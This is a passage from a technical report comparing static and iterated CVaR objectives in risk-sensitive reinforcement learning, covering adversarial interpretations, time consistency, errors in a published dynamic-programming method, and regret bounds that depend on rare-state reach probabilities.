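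| Average loss | 0.022 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The static adversary generally needs to remember the losses so far, because the right factor for a trajectory depends on its total loss. The iterated adversary, like the learner, needs only the current state and step.

Chow and colleagues interpret the static game as protection against errors in the model, and the iterated game can be interpreted similarly. Suppose a policy has an iterated loss of 0.35 at α = 0.2. Its average loss is then at most 0.35 in any environment where no transition is more than five times as likely as in the model. A static loss of 0.11 guarantees an average loss of at most 0.11, but only if the errors along each trajectory multiply to no more than five. If the model understates the chance of failure at every step, for instance because all its data come from calm weather, the errors compound and only the iterated guarantee is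 likely to apply.

Both games assume a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues also use a stage-by-stage version of the static game to search for the best policy, but *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* gives reason for caution about this method of planning.

### A bound at level αⁿ

The adversaries also show how pessimistic iterated CVaR can become. Suppose an episode contains n random transitions. The iterated adversary multiplies each transition probability by at most 1/α, so it multiplies the probability of a whole trajectory by at most

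(1/α) · (1/α) · … · (1/α) = 1/αⁿ.

The altered probabilities of all trajectories still sum to 1. A static adversary at level αⁿ faces only these two restrictions, so it can copy anything the iterated adversary does and may be able to do worse. For any fixed policy, therefore (own derivation),

iterated loss at level α ≤ static loss at level αⁿ.

In the two-stage case, αⁿ is 0.04, so the static adversary can multiply the probability of any trajectory by up to 25. It raises the probability of losing 1 from 0.01 to 0.25 and assigns the remaining 0.75 to the loss of 0.4, for an average loss of 0.55. The iterated loss is only 0.35. To reach 0.55, the iterated adversary would have to make the danger state certain by multiplying its probability by 10, but the limit is 5.

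The iterated and static losses can be equal. In this case, a per-step level of √0.2, or about 0.447, gives an iterated loss of 0.11, the same as the static loss at level 0.2 (own calculation). All the outcomes with a loss then fit inside the worst share at both stages, so both adversaries can raise the probability of every loss by the maximum factor allowed.

The bound doesn't run the other way. A small iterated loss does not guarantee a small static loss at αⁿ, or even at α. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, give an example with four equally likely branches, each with four equally likely outcomes, at α = 0.75. In its simplest version, each outcome is a loss of 1 or 0:

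- If two branches always lose and the other two lose half the time, the static loss is 1 and the iterated loss is 8/9.
- If three branches lose three times out of four and the last never loses, the static loss is 0.75 and the iterated loss is 1.

So iterated CVaR is not always the more cautious of the two at the same α, contrary to what many practitioners assume.

An invented case at α = 0.2 illustrates the reason. The start leads with probability 0.1 to a state where the learner always loses 1, and with probability 0.9 to a state where it loses 1 with probability 1/9. The total chance of losing is 0.2, so the static loss is 1. The iterated loss is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 5/9, or about 0.78. The static adversary lowers the chance of the second state from 0.9 to 0.5, so it can multiply the chance of losing there by 9. The iterated adversary can multiply a probability by at most 5 at each transition,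 regardless of how little it changes the probabilities at other transitions.

### Does the number have a plain meaning?

The earlier objection that iterated CVaR is hard to interpret and too cautious also comes up in practice. Iancu and colleagues report that managers they spoke to felt such measures could be "overly conservative". Devolder and Lebègue (2014) raise a similar concern in *Iterated VaR or CTE Measures*, which studies a pension fund that guarantees a fixed return. They found that iterated measures can make the fund's required capital expensive, and warned that the safety level needs to be chosen carefully.

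One reply is that a CVaR of a CVaR can have a clear meaning. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, consider a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure of the income distribution. Taking the CVaR at 0.05 over incomes, and then at 0.5 over possible distributions, gives the average income of the poorest 5%, averaged over the less favourable half of the distributions. This is easy to understand because the two layers describe different kinds of uncertainty, but a verbal description like this isn't much help with fifty layers that all describe the same kind.

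Interpreting iterated CVaR in terms of model error is a better reply, because this interpretation works for any number of steps. The iterated value is the average return guaranteed when every transition probability may be too low by a factor of up to 1/α. An engineer can judge how large that factor should be, perhaps more easily than the right share of bad episodes.

Part of the objection still holds, though, because the iterated value depends on when uncertainty is resolved. Suppose a machine has a 4% chance of a loss of 1. If a single random event decides the outcome, the iterated loss at α = 0.2 is 0.2. If there is instead a 20% chance of a fault, and then a 20% chance that the fault causes the loss, the iterated loss is 1 (own calculation). The static loss is 0.2 in both cases because the total loss has the same distribution. A modeller therefore can't determine the iterated value from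 a log of total returns alone, and may change the objective without noticing by splitting one step into two.

The right α therefore depends on the number of random transitions. With ten transitions at α = 0.2, αⁿ is about one in ten million, and the bound allows a value close to the worst possible outcome. A per-step level of about 0.74 is enough to keep the iterated loss over the same ten transitions no higher than the static loss at level 0.05 (own calculation). Most comparisons use the same α for both objectives, which may make the iterated one look needlessly conservative.

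Another option is a measure that gives the same value whether it is applied once or at every step. The entropic risk measure, (1/γ) · ln E[exp(γ · loss)], has this property when there is no discounting, and it also allows backward planning. Osogami objects that it can't represent some reasonable preferences. An example is the choice between two routes on a day with a 10% chance of busy traffic. Route P takes 10 minutes in normal traffic and between 20 and 80 minutes in busy traffic. Route Q takes up to 20 minutes in normal traffic and exactly 50 in busy traffic. Both take 14 minutes on average.

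Some of Osogami's colleagues preferred P and others preferred Q. The entropic measure doesn't rank P ahead of Q for any γ, but iterated CVaR at α = 0.5 does, with values of 21 minutes for P and 22 for Q. Static CVaR can also rank P first, but planning with it requires more information than the current state and step.

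## Whether a plan must still look best midway through an episode

An objective is time-consistent if a plan that is optimal at the start of an episode is still optimal, by the same criterion, from every state it later reaches. Iterated CVaR has this property. Static CVaR lacks it because it ranks plans over whole episodes from the start, so the best plan can stop being optimal when it is re-evaluated midway.

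Take α = 0.5 and an episode that ends without loss with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4 the agent enters a bad state, where it can accept a sure loss of 0.8 or take a gamble that loses 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.2 with probability 0.3. The losses are as follows (own calculation):

| Action in the bad state | Static CVaR from the start | CVaR from the bad state | Iterated CVaR from the start |
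|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.608 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sure loss | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Seen from the start, the worst half of episodes contains every episode that reaches the bad state (probability 0.4), plus another 0.1 of probability from episodes without loss. Static CVaR therefore depends only on the average loss in the bad state, as in the earlier two-stage case. The gamble loses 0.76 on average there, which is less than 0.8, and its static CVaR is (0.4 · 0.76)/0.5 = 0.608.

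Once the agent is in the bad state, episodes without loss are no longer possible. Under the gamble, the worst half of the remaining outcomes are all losses of 1, so the same criterion at the same α now favours the sure loss, even though the plan already allowed for reaching this state. The preferred choice changes in this way for every α between about 0.37 and 0.93. Below that range the criterion favours the sure loss at both times, and above it the gamble (own calculation).

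Under iterated CVaR, the sure loss is the better choice at both times. The recursion works backward, so it first values the gamble at 1 in the bad state and then uses that value at the start. At α = 0.4, however, the bad state makes up the whole tail, so a plan could add a needless loss of up to 0.8 in the other state without changing its iterated value at the start (own calculation). A plan that is optimal at the start may therefore not be optimal later, but backward planning always finds one that is optimal at both times. Under static CVaR, no such plan exists in this example.

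### What should count in the middle of an episode

The most important words in the definition are "by the same criterion". Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, trace the idea to Richard Bellman's principle that a policy designed well at the first stage should not need to change at a later one. They call this principle "rather vague" because it leaves open which criterion to apply at the later stages.

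Shapiro's earlier paper, *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming* (2008), gives a more specific condition, that the optimality of a policy at any state should not depend on states that can't happen in the future. Static CVaR violates this. Under static CVaR, the gamble in the example would be optimal if the chance of entering the bad state were below about 54%, and the sure loss would be optimal if it were above (own calculation). Yet an agent already in the bad state faces the same options and consequences in both cases.

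Two results rule out most objectives that would pass this test and still depend only on the distribution of total returns, as static CVaR does. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that iterate static ones. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2012) considers iterated coherent measures. Coherent measures include CVaR, and one of their defining properties is that doubling every loss doubles the risk. The paper shows that, on finite scenario trees, the mean and the worst case are the only iterated coherent measures that depend solely on the distribution of the total.

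For α strictly between 0 and 1, then, a designer has to choose between static and iterated CVaR. Anyone can check static CVaR from a log of total returns, but its ranking of plans sometimes reverses midway through an episode. Iterated CVaR avoids these reversals but depends on when uncertainty is resolved, as in the machine-fault example. The entropic measure avoids the choice because it is not coherent, but it has the limitations that Osogami pointed out.

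### Committing to the plan

Defenders of static CVaR can reply that the agent never has to decide again, because it can commit to its plan at the start and track the remaining budget as it acts.

In the example, let the return be 1 minus the loss, received at the end. The best starting budget is 1, and it is still 1 when the agent enters the bad state. No return can exceed that budget, so the mean shortfall equals the mean loss, and the agent gambles. If it replanned in that state, it would pick a new budget of 0.2 and take the sure loss, which is better at any budget below 2/3 (own calculation). The reversal therefore comes entirely from resetting the budget.

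Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) generalise this point in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*. They consider a family of optimisation problems, one for each starting time, and call it time-consistent if the optimal strategies for the original problem remain optimal for all the later ones. They show that a large class of problems is time-consistent once the modeller chooses an adequate state variable. For static CVaR, the budget is such a variable. But the later problems then minimise the shortfall below a threshold chosen at the start, rather than maximise the CVaR of the remaining return, so someone who cares about the CVaR of the remaining return will still see a reversal.

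Whether commitment is credible depends on who can reset the budget. A program that runs unattended looks up the action for its state and budget and takes it, so commitment takes no extra effort. Commitment is much less secure with a human supervisor. An operator who watches the agent enter the bad state, and who cares about the worst half of what can still happen, will step in and take the sure loss, making the plan's static CVaR 0.64 instead of 0.608. The same happens with software that replans at every step using the original α, or that loses track of the budget after a restart.

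Judging a plan from the start of the episode also needs a justification, because a modeller who begins the episode one step later, in the bad state, gets the opposite recommendation. A company that runs a fleet of vehicles and pays for all the losses has a good justification. Out of 1,000 episodes, about 400 reach the bad state, and in those the gamble loses about 304 in total, compared with 320 for the sure loss (own calculation). The justification is weaker if a different passenger bears the loss each time, because a passenger in the bad state gains nothing from the 600 episodes that went well and may never have agreed to the plan.

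Time inconsistency is a serious objection to static CVaR when someone can intervene midway through an episode and has reason to, but a minor one when nobody can intervene.

### Three kinds of agent

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, compare three ways for an agent to use CVaR over several steps:

- A fixed agent applies CVaR at the same α to the distribution of remaining returns, afresh in each state.
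- A precommitted agent judges everything from the start and sticks to the resulting plan. This is static CVaR with commitment.
- A nested agent uses iterated CVaR.

They call both the precommitted and the nested agent time-consistent because each carries out the choices it planned. This definition is looser than the one used here, since the precommitted agent sticks to its plan only by changing its risk level along the way.

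Their first illustration is a small decision tree at α = 0.1. Going left at the start yields −4 for certain. Going right yields 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice, where the agent can take a certain 0 or a gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Evaluated at the start, going right and planning to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7, while going right and planning to take the certain 0 has a CVaR of 0. At the second choice, however, the gamble has a CVaR of −2, so the certain 0 is better. The fixed agent therefore plans to gamble but takes the certain 0 when it reaches the second choice, which lowers its CVaR from the start from 0.7 to 0. The precommitted agent gambles because it raises its risk level from 0.1 to 1 at the second choice.

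A second version of the tree shows a drawback of the nested agent. Gagne and Dayan give each option at the second choice a small chance of starting a chain of events that could end in −5. The probability of −5 is 0.001 from the second choice, and so 0.0001 from the start (own calculation). The chain passes through four random transitions, and iterated CVaR at α = 0.1 treats each bad turn as certain. The nested agent therefore values going right at −5 and prefers the certain loss of 4. Going right and then taking the otherwise certain 0 has a static CVaR of −0.005 (own calculation), and few people would accept a certain loss of 4 to avoid that risk. The example is built to make the nested agent look bad, and a per-step α closer to 1 would make the effect less extreme.

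#### The evidence from people

Gagne and Dayan also fitted a CVaR model to human choices in the two-step task, a standard psychology experiment. In each of 200 trials, a participant chooses between two options, and the choice determines which of two second-stage states they reach with 70% probability and which with 30%. They then choose again and may receive a reward, with probabilities that drift over time. The data came from 792 people who had responded on every trial, out of more than 2,000 in an existing dataset.

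The model estimated a separate α for each person. After a penalty for its extra parameters, it fitted slightly better overall than a model that used only averages, and it fitted better for 40.2% of participants individually. Many of these people had an estimated α below 0.2, which is strong risk aversion for such low stakes. In a model without risk sensitivity, their caution appeared as slow learning or a habit of repeating earlier choices. The estimated α also reflects dislike of unknown reward probabilities, which differs slightly from dislike of risk.

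These data don't show which kind of agent people resemble. Gagne and Dayan got equivalent results with all three variants, because the variants can't diverge enough over two short stages. They therefore designed a gridworld, a simulated grid of cells, as the basis for future experiments. The agent starts in the top left corner. It receives a reward of 3 for leaving the grid on the right, -2 for leaving on the left, and -15 for falling off the bottom. Any move can push the agent down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so.

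At α = 0.18, the three agents behave differently:

- The precommitted agent heads right from every cell, even in the bottom row. If it had started in the bottom row at the same α, it would have headed left.
- The fixed agent heads right at first, but turns back if it slips to a lower row.
- The nested agent heads left from the start.

The differences shrink at much higher or lower values of α. The results come from simulations with no human participants. Gagne and Dayan expect people to abandon a commitment more readily when earlier outcomes seem irreversible, or when the situation no longer resembles the one in which they made it. An experimenter could test how much people value commitment by selling them insurance against slips before they set off.

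### Carrying a risk level instead of a budget

Gagne and Dayan computed the precommitted policy with a method from Chow and colleagues that tracks a changing risk level from state to state instead of the budget. This influential method turned out to have an error that shows why planning for static CVaR is easy to get wrong.

It starts from a correct formula that Chow and colleagues take from Pflug and Pichler. For a fixed policy whose return X depends on the next state s′,

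CVaR_α(X) = min over ξ of Σ over s′ of p(s′) · ξ(s′) · CVaR_{α·ξ(s′)}(X given s′).

Here ξ(s′) is the factor, at most 1/α, by which the static adversary multiplies the probability of s′. After the move to s′, the risk level changes from α to α·ξ(s′). The more the adversary has raised the probability of s′, the closer the new level is to 1, and the less it can distort the probabilities of later transitions.

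In the worked example, the adversary doubles the probability of the bad state from 0.4 to 0.8. The risk level in that state becomes 0.5 · 2 = 1, so the agent compares options by their plain averages and chooses to gamble. The formula gives a loss of 0.8 · 0.76 = 0.608, as before.

Chow and colleagues find the best policy by working backward and choosing the best action for every combination of state and risk level. This is practical partly because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a budget can range as widely as the returns do. They also showed that the adversary's problem at each step is easy to solve and that interpolating between a limited number of risk levels causes only a bounded error. They claimed that a single computation would give the optimal policy for every starting state and every α.

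Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this claim is false, however finely one divides the risk levels. The formula is correct for a fixed policy, but the error comes from using it to choose actions.

For static CVaR, the learner picks a policy and the adversary then picks the worst factors for that policy. In the backward computation, the adversary picks the factors for a transition first, and the learner chooses its next action knowing the resulting risk level. The learner has gained the right to respond, so the computed value can be too high:

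max over policies of min over ξ ≤ min over ξ of max over policies.

Chow and colleagues treated the two sides as equal. Both sides are 0.608 in the worked example above (own calculation), but Hau and colleagues found a simple case in which the two sides differ.

At α = 0.5, the episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. One state pays 10. In the other, the learner chooses between a certain 0 and a lottery that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The table shows the value of each choice for three of the adversary's options (own calculation from their formulas):

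| Adversary's probability for the state with the choice | Risk level there | Lottery | Certain 0 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If the learner commits to the lottery, the adversary picks 0.4 and the value is −14. If it commits to the certain 0, the adversary picks 1 and the value is 0. The best achievable static CVaR is therefore 0. The backward computation instead lets the learner switch after seeing the adversary's choice. The adversary's best choice is then 0.6, and the computed value is 4, which no policy can achieve.

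The error can also lead to a bad policy. In another example from Hau and colleagues, again at α = 0.5, the method computes a value of 100, but the policy it selects has a true static CVaR of 0. An action that the method never selects would give 50. Increasing one reward makes this shortfall arbitrarily large, and similar examples exist for every α strictly between 0 and 1. The finding undermines the optimality claims of several later papers that built on the method, and it affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles. The precommitted policy in Gagne and Dayan's gridworld may also not be exactly optimal, although their decision tree is small enough to check by hand.

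### Why the risk levels conflict

Godbout and Durand, in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the failure by asking when the computed value of a policy equals its true static CVaR. The computed value is never too low. It is correct exactly when someone can assign a risk level to every point of every possible episode so that three conditions hold together:

- The levels reproduce the worst distortion of whole episodes, as static CVaR defines it.
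- The adversary's altered probabilities add up to 1 at every step.
- At its assigned level, the policy takes the action that it actually took.

The formula works for evaluating policies that ignore the risk level because they always meet the last condition, but a policy that responds to the level may not meet it. In the example with the computed value of 100, the method's policy takes its second action in the critical state when the risk level is at most 0.5, and its first action otherwise. The computation assigns that state a level of 0.5, so the policy takes the second action. But the worst distortion for an agent that takes the second action doubles the probability of the state, which requires a level of 1, and at that level the policy would take the first action. No assignment of levels satisfies both requirements, so the backward computation misses the worst case.

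Godbout and Durand also show that even a better algorithm could not always find one policy that is best for every starting α. In the same example, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in the critical state under their best policies, but the best actions there are the second, the third and the first, respectively. A table that lists one action for each state and risk level can't contain all three. Godbout and Durand recommend looking for the best policy for one starting level at a time, or identifying the problems in which this conflict can't arise.

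Tracking the remaining budget avoids both difficulties. Hau and colleagues note that their result does not affect methods that track accumulated rewards. Those methods maximise over both the threshold and the policy, so the order of maximisation makes no difference. A single table can serve every α, because the backward equations for the mean shortfall do not contain α and only the choice of starting budget depends on it (own derivation). An agent can therefore commit reliably to static CVaR if it tracks the return it still needs instead of a risk level.

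## How the chance of reaching rare states sets the regret of iterated CVaR

So far, the comparison of plans has assumed known transition probabilities, but a learner has to estimate them. Under static CVaR, errors in its estimates for rare states matter little, because an error in a state counts roughly in proportion to the chance of visiting that state. Under iterated CVaR, a state that occurs once in 10,000 episodes can determine the whole value of a policy, even though the learner rarely gets data about it.

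### ICVaR-RM

Du and colleagues call their algorithm ICVaR-RM (RM for regret minimisation). It follows the optimistic scheme of UCBVI, but estimates the value of each action in each state as the reward plus the CVaR, rather than the average, of the next state's estimated value. It then adds the bonus (H/α)·√(L/n) and caps the result at H, the highest possible return.

n is the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state, at any step of any earlier episode. L is log(5KHSA/δ), where δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The bonus comes from Brown's inequality, which limits how far a CVaR estimated from n samples can lie from the true CVaR.

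The algorithm doesn't use the probability of reaching a state, so the learner doesn't need to know it. This probability appears only in the regret analysis.

### The bound

Let w_min be the minimum reach probability, the smallest positive chance with which any policy visits any state at any step. The main theorem of Du and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for large enough K, the regret of ICVaR-RM is at most a constant times

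min{ 1/√w_min , 1/√(α^{H−1}) } · (HS√(KHA)/α) · log(KHSA/δ).

The regret still grows like √K, as it does for static CVaR, but the factor in front is new. With α = 0.05, H = 5 and w_min = 0.01, this factor is min(10, 400) = 10. With H and w_min unchanged, the second expression is smaller only when α is above about 0.32 (own calculation), so the hardest state to reach usually sets the bound for a cautious learner.

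Suppose there are also S = 10 states and A = 4 actions. Regret can never exceed HK, because each episode adds at most H. Without its constant and logarithm, the bound falls below HK only after about 80 million episodes (own calculation). The full proof also contains a second term that does not grow with K. This term is proportional to min{1/w_min, 1/α^{H−1}}, without the square roots, which is why the theorem holds only for large K.

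### Where the factor comes from

The proof uses the distorted transition probabilities introduced earlier, which move all the probability onto the worst fraction α of next states. It has three stages.

The first concerns a single CVaR. Let V be the true value of the current policy at the next step, let V̄ be the learner's optimistic estimate, and let q be the distorted probabilities that belong to V. The CVaR of V equals the average of V under q. The CVaR of V̄ is the lowest average that any permitted distortion can produce, so it can't exceed the average of V̄ under q. Subtracting gives

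CVaR_α(V̄) − CVaR_α(V) ≤ Σ over s′ of q(s′) · [ V̄(s′) − V(s′) ].

Du and colleagues prove this inequality by sorting the next states and tracking how their ranks change. The two-sentence proof above uses the adversarial definition of CVaR instead (own derivation).

Applying the inequality again at every later step shows that the overestimate at the start of an episode is at most the sum of the estimation errors in all the states, each multiplied by its state's distorted visitation probability, the chance of reaching the state if every transition came from the worst share α. The error for an action tried n times is of order (H/α)·√(SL/n). The extra √S appears because the learner takes the CVaR of its own estimates, which depend on the same data, so the error bound has to hold for every value function at once.

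The last stage brings in the data. The errors count according to the distorted visitation probability, but the number of tries n grows according to the true one. Du and colleagues limit the ratio of the two in two ways:

- The distorted probability is at most 1 and the true one is at least w_min, so the ratio is at most 1/w_min.
- Each transition probability grows by a factor of at most 1/α, and a state at step h lies behind h − 1 transitions, so the ratio is at most 1/α^{h−1}.

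The smaller limit applies, and it enters the regret under a square root because the errors shrink like 1/√n.

In the earlier calculation for static CVaR, a state that the policy visits with probability p added about 2√(pK) to the total error over K episodes. Iterated CVaR weights the error at that state by the distorted probability q instead of p, so the total becomes about 2q√(K/p). With p = 1/10,000, q = 1 and a million episodes, the totals are 20 for static CVaR and 200,000 for iterated CVaR, before dividing both by α (own calculation).

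The iterated adversary can increase a transition's probability by a factor of up to 1/α at every step, so the ratio between a state's weight in the objective and how often the learner visits it can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

The bound can be loose because w_min is a minimum over all states, including harmless ones. Suppose a designer takes the example with w_min = 0.01 and adds a pleasant state that occurs once in 100 million episodes. The factor rises from 10 to 400 (own calculation), although the new state may have a distorted visitation probability of zero and contribute nothing to the regret. The theorem is a worst-case guarantee, so a particular environment can be much easier than its w_min suggests.

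### A chain of rare transitions

Du and colleagues construct an environment in which every algorithm's regret depends on the reach probability, so the factor in the upper bound is not just the result of a loose proof.

The environment is a chain of n states with no rewards, where n is less than H/2. From the chain, the learner drops into one of three end states and stays there. The good end state pays 1 per step, the fair one 0.8 and the bad one 0.2. The transition probabilities depend on a number μ between α and 1/3:

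| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| First | second state with probability μ, fair with μ, bad with μ, otherwise good |
| Second to second-last | next state in the chain with probability μ, otherwise good |
| Last, ordinary action | bad with probability α, otherwise fair |
| Last, better action | bad with probability α − η, otherwise fair |

Only the choice in the last state matters, and one of the A actions there is slightly safer than the rest. The learner reaches that state with probability μ^{n−1} whatever it does, and this probability is also the minimum reach probability.

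Under iterated CVaR, the last state decides everything. At each point in the chain, moving further along is the worst thing that can happen. Its probability μ is greater than α, so it fills the whole worst share by itself, and the distorted chance of reaching the last state is 1. (In the first state this requires a small η. Otherwise, dropping straight into the bad end state would be worse.) In the last state, an ordinary action leads to the bad end state with distorted probability 1, and the better action leads to the fair one with distorted probability η/α. Choosing an ordinary action therefore costs

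0.6 · (H − n) · η/α

in every episode, including the many episodes that never get near the last state.

How long does it take to find the better action? As with the slot machines in the static lower bound, the learner needs about α/η² tries of each action to detect a difference of η in a failure probability near α. With A actions this makes Aα/η² visits to the last state. Each episode provides a visit only with probability w_min, so the learner needs about

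K = Aα / (w_min · η²)

episodes. Put the other way round, after K episodes a difference of η = √(αA/(w_min·K)) is still hard to detect. An undetected difference of that size costs about Hη/α per episode, and over K episodes the regret is of order

K · (H/α) · √(αA/(w_min·K)) = H√(AK/(α·w_min)).

The factor 1/√w_min is therefore unavoidable in general. No exploration strategy helps here, because no action makes the chain any faster to travel.

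A second environment covers the case where w_min is below α^{H−1}. Each transition in its chain has probability α, and the lower bound becomes √(AK/α^{H−1}). To push w_min down, Du and colleagues add another chain of even rarer states that lead only to good rewards. Those states don't affect the regret, which confirms that the probability of reaching harmless states doesn't matter.

In the first construction, all policies reach the last state equally often, so we can't tell from it whether the regret depends on the smallest or the largest chance of reaching that state over all policies. Where actions do affect the route, a learner could deliberately seek out the rare state.

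### The same mistake under static CVaR

In an example with μ = 0.1, α = 0.05, n = 4 and H = 20, the learner reaches the last state once in 1,000 episodes on average. The better action there lowers the failure probability by η = 0.0025, which raises the iterated value at the start from 3.2 to 3.68. Choosing an ordinary action instead adds 0.48 to the regret per episode (own calculation).

Static CVaR looks at the worst 5% of whole episodes. Only two kinds of episode matter (own calculation):

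| Route | Return | Probability with an ordinary action | Probability with the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the whole chain, then bad | 3.2 | 0.00005 | 0.0000475 |
| Straight into the bad end state | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The worst 5% of episodes consists of all those of the first kind and enough of the second to fill the rest. This gives a static CVaR of 3.7994 for an ordinary action and 3.79943 for the better one. Choosing an ordinary action therefore lowers the static CVaR by 0.00003 per episode, about 0.00006 times as much as it lowers the iterated CVaR. Over 10,000 episodes, this mistake adds 4,800 to the iterated regret and 0.3 to the static regret.

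Rarity accounts for most of the difference, a factor of 0.001. The remaining factor of 1/16 arises because the static tail is already full of episodes that went bad at the first step, so when a disaster at the end of the chain is avoided, another of these episodes takes its place in the tail. If the first state could not lead straight to the bad end state, the static loss would be exactly 0.001 times the iterated loss (own calculation).

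These numbers can be used to argue against either objective. A static learner may never find out which action is safer in the last state, and this will barely increase its regret. But the better action prevents a bad ending in only one episode out of 400,000, and within the last state it raises the average return by only 0.024 (own calculation). The iterated loss of 0.48 is large because the objective treats reaching that state as certain and then divides the small difference in failure probability by α. A high iterated regret therefore doesn't show that bad outcomes are frequent.

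The learner needs about 8,000 tries of each action to tell the two apart, which takes about 8 million episodes per action (own calculation, ignoring constant factors). Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse the bad ending is than the 0.2 per step this example assigns to it.

### What remains between the bounds

The upper and lower bounds on regret both grow like √(AK) and have the same factor for rare states. They differ in their dependence on S, H and α. The ratios below are this report's own calculations and leave out constants and logarithms.

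| Case | Upper bound | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_min above α^{H−1} | HS√(KHA)/(α√w_min) | H√(AK/(α·w_min)) | S√(H/α) |
| w_min below α^{H−1} | HS√(KHA/α^{H+1}) | √(AK/α^{H−1}) | S·H^{1.5}/α |

With S = 10, H = 5 and α = 0.05, the first ratio is 100. Du and colleagues are right to describe their algorithm as near-optimal only with respect to K.

Part of the gap also appears at α = 1, where the objective is the ordinary average return and the bound is √(HS) times larger than the best known one. Du and colleagues attribute this to their simple bonus and argue that the variance-based (Bernstein) bonuses behind the best risk-neutral results don't work for CVaR in general. Such a bonus does work for static CVaR, as the earlier analysis of CVaR-UCBVI showed, because fixing the starting budget turns the problem into one about averages. The iterated objective has a separate threshold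 at every state and step, so the same method doesn't carry over directly. Du and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can be optimal for both the average and the risk-sensitive case.

The exponential dependence on H survives in environments with too many states to list. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, assume that the transition probabilities are a weighted mixture of known features, with d unknown weights at each step. Their algorithm estimates the weights by regression. Instead of predicting the next state's value, the regression predicts how far that value falls short of a threshold, and the learner picks the threshold about which its data leave the most uncertainty. Up to logarithms, the regret is at most

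√( (d²H⁴ + dH⁶) · K / α^{H+1} ),

and Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of √(d²K/α^{H−1}). The number of states no longer appears, but a power of 1/α that grows with H is in both expressions. The reach probability has dropped out of the upper bound as well, so a learner with a small α loses the protection that a moderate w_min gave it in the finite case. At α = 0.05 and H = 5, the combined factor in α is 8,000, compared with 200 in the bound of Du and colleagues when w_min is 0.01 (own calculation).

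Chen and colleagues also study a learner that sees no rewards and is told only which of two trajectories a person prefers. Its regret bound contains the same α^{H+1} and a further term for how hard it is to infer the rewards.

This factor depends heavily on the designer's choice of α. With ten random transitions, 1/√(α^{H−1}) is 3,125 at α = 0.2, but only about 4.5 at the milder per-step level of 0.74 from the earlier comparison with static CVaR (own calculation). A milder level therefore removes most of the guaranteed regret, but it protects less against modelling errors.

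### The experiment

Du and colleagues tested ICVaR-RM in a small simulated environment with H layers. After the first layer, each layer has three states, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.4. One action leads to the state with reward 0.4 with probability 0.999 and to the state with reward 0 otherwise. Every other action leads to the state with reward 1 or the state with reward 0 with equal probability. In the basic setting, α is 0.05, H is 5, and there are 13 states and 5 actions. Each algorithm ran for 10,000 episodes in each of 20 independent runs.

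ICVaR-RM had much lower regret than EULER and RSVI2, but both competitors were built for other objectives. EULER maximises the average return, so it should learn to prefer the coin flip, which has an average reward of 0.5, against about 0.4 for the safe action. Under iterated CVaR, the coin flip has a value of 0 per transition and the safe action 0.392. The better EULER learns its own task, the more reliably its iterated regret grows by 1.568 per episode (own calculation). RSVI2 maximises an exponential utility and would prefer the safe action if its risk parameter were below about −0.83 (own calculation). The comparison shows that optimising a different objective leads to high iterated regret, but it provides little evidence about whether ICVaR-RM explores well.

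The claim that the results match the theory is also doubtful. According to the paper, regret rises as α or δ increases, but the bound falls as either increases, because it contains 1/α and the logarithm of 1/δ. The paper may have reversed the direction by mistake. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of states from that of the number of steps, since each extra layer adds three states.

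The basic setting has a more serious problem. The bonus (H/α)·√(L/n) equals 100·√(21.9/n), which stays above the cap of 5 until the learner has tried an action about 8,760 times in the same state. A state's estimated value can't drop below the cap until this has happened for all five actions, which takes about 43,800 visits. The learner visits a state at most once per episode and plays only 10,000 episodes. With the published bonus, every estimate would therefore stay at 5, and the tie-breaking rule would determine every action (own calculation). Either the code used a smaller bonus, or the low regret came from the tie-breaking rule.

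These runs also could not have tested the size of the bound. The minimum reach probability in the basic setting is 0.000125, from one transition of probability 0.001 followed by three of probability 0.5. The bound is therefore about 58 million, ignoring constants and logarithms, while no policy can have a regret above 15,680 over 10,000 episodes (own calculation). The evidence for the role of rare states comes from the proofs.

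### Finding a good policy and then stopping

Regret adds up how far the value of each policy the learner plays falls short of the best value. In some applications only the final policy matters, for instance when a company trains a system in a test area before releasing it. The usual measure is then the number of episodes the learner needs to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best.

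Du and colleagues give a second algorithm for this purpose, ICVaR-BPI (for best policy identification). In addition to the optimistic estimate, it computes a pessimistic one for the current policy, and an upper limit on the distance between the two. It carries this limit backward from the last step using the distorted version of the estimated transition probabilities, so uncertainty about bad next states counts most. When the limit at the starting state drops to ε, the algorithm stops and returns its current policy. The number of episodes it uses is at most, up to logarithms,

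min{ 1/w_min , 1/α^{H−1} } · H³S²A / (ε²α²).

The factor for rare states no longer has a square root. Since the error shrinks like 1/√K, halving it takes four times as many episodes, and a factor of 10 in the regret becomes a factor of 100 in the number of episodes. (A sentence after the theorem assigns the two parts of the minimum to large and small α the wrong way round. The remark after the regret theorem has them right.)

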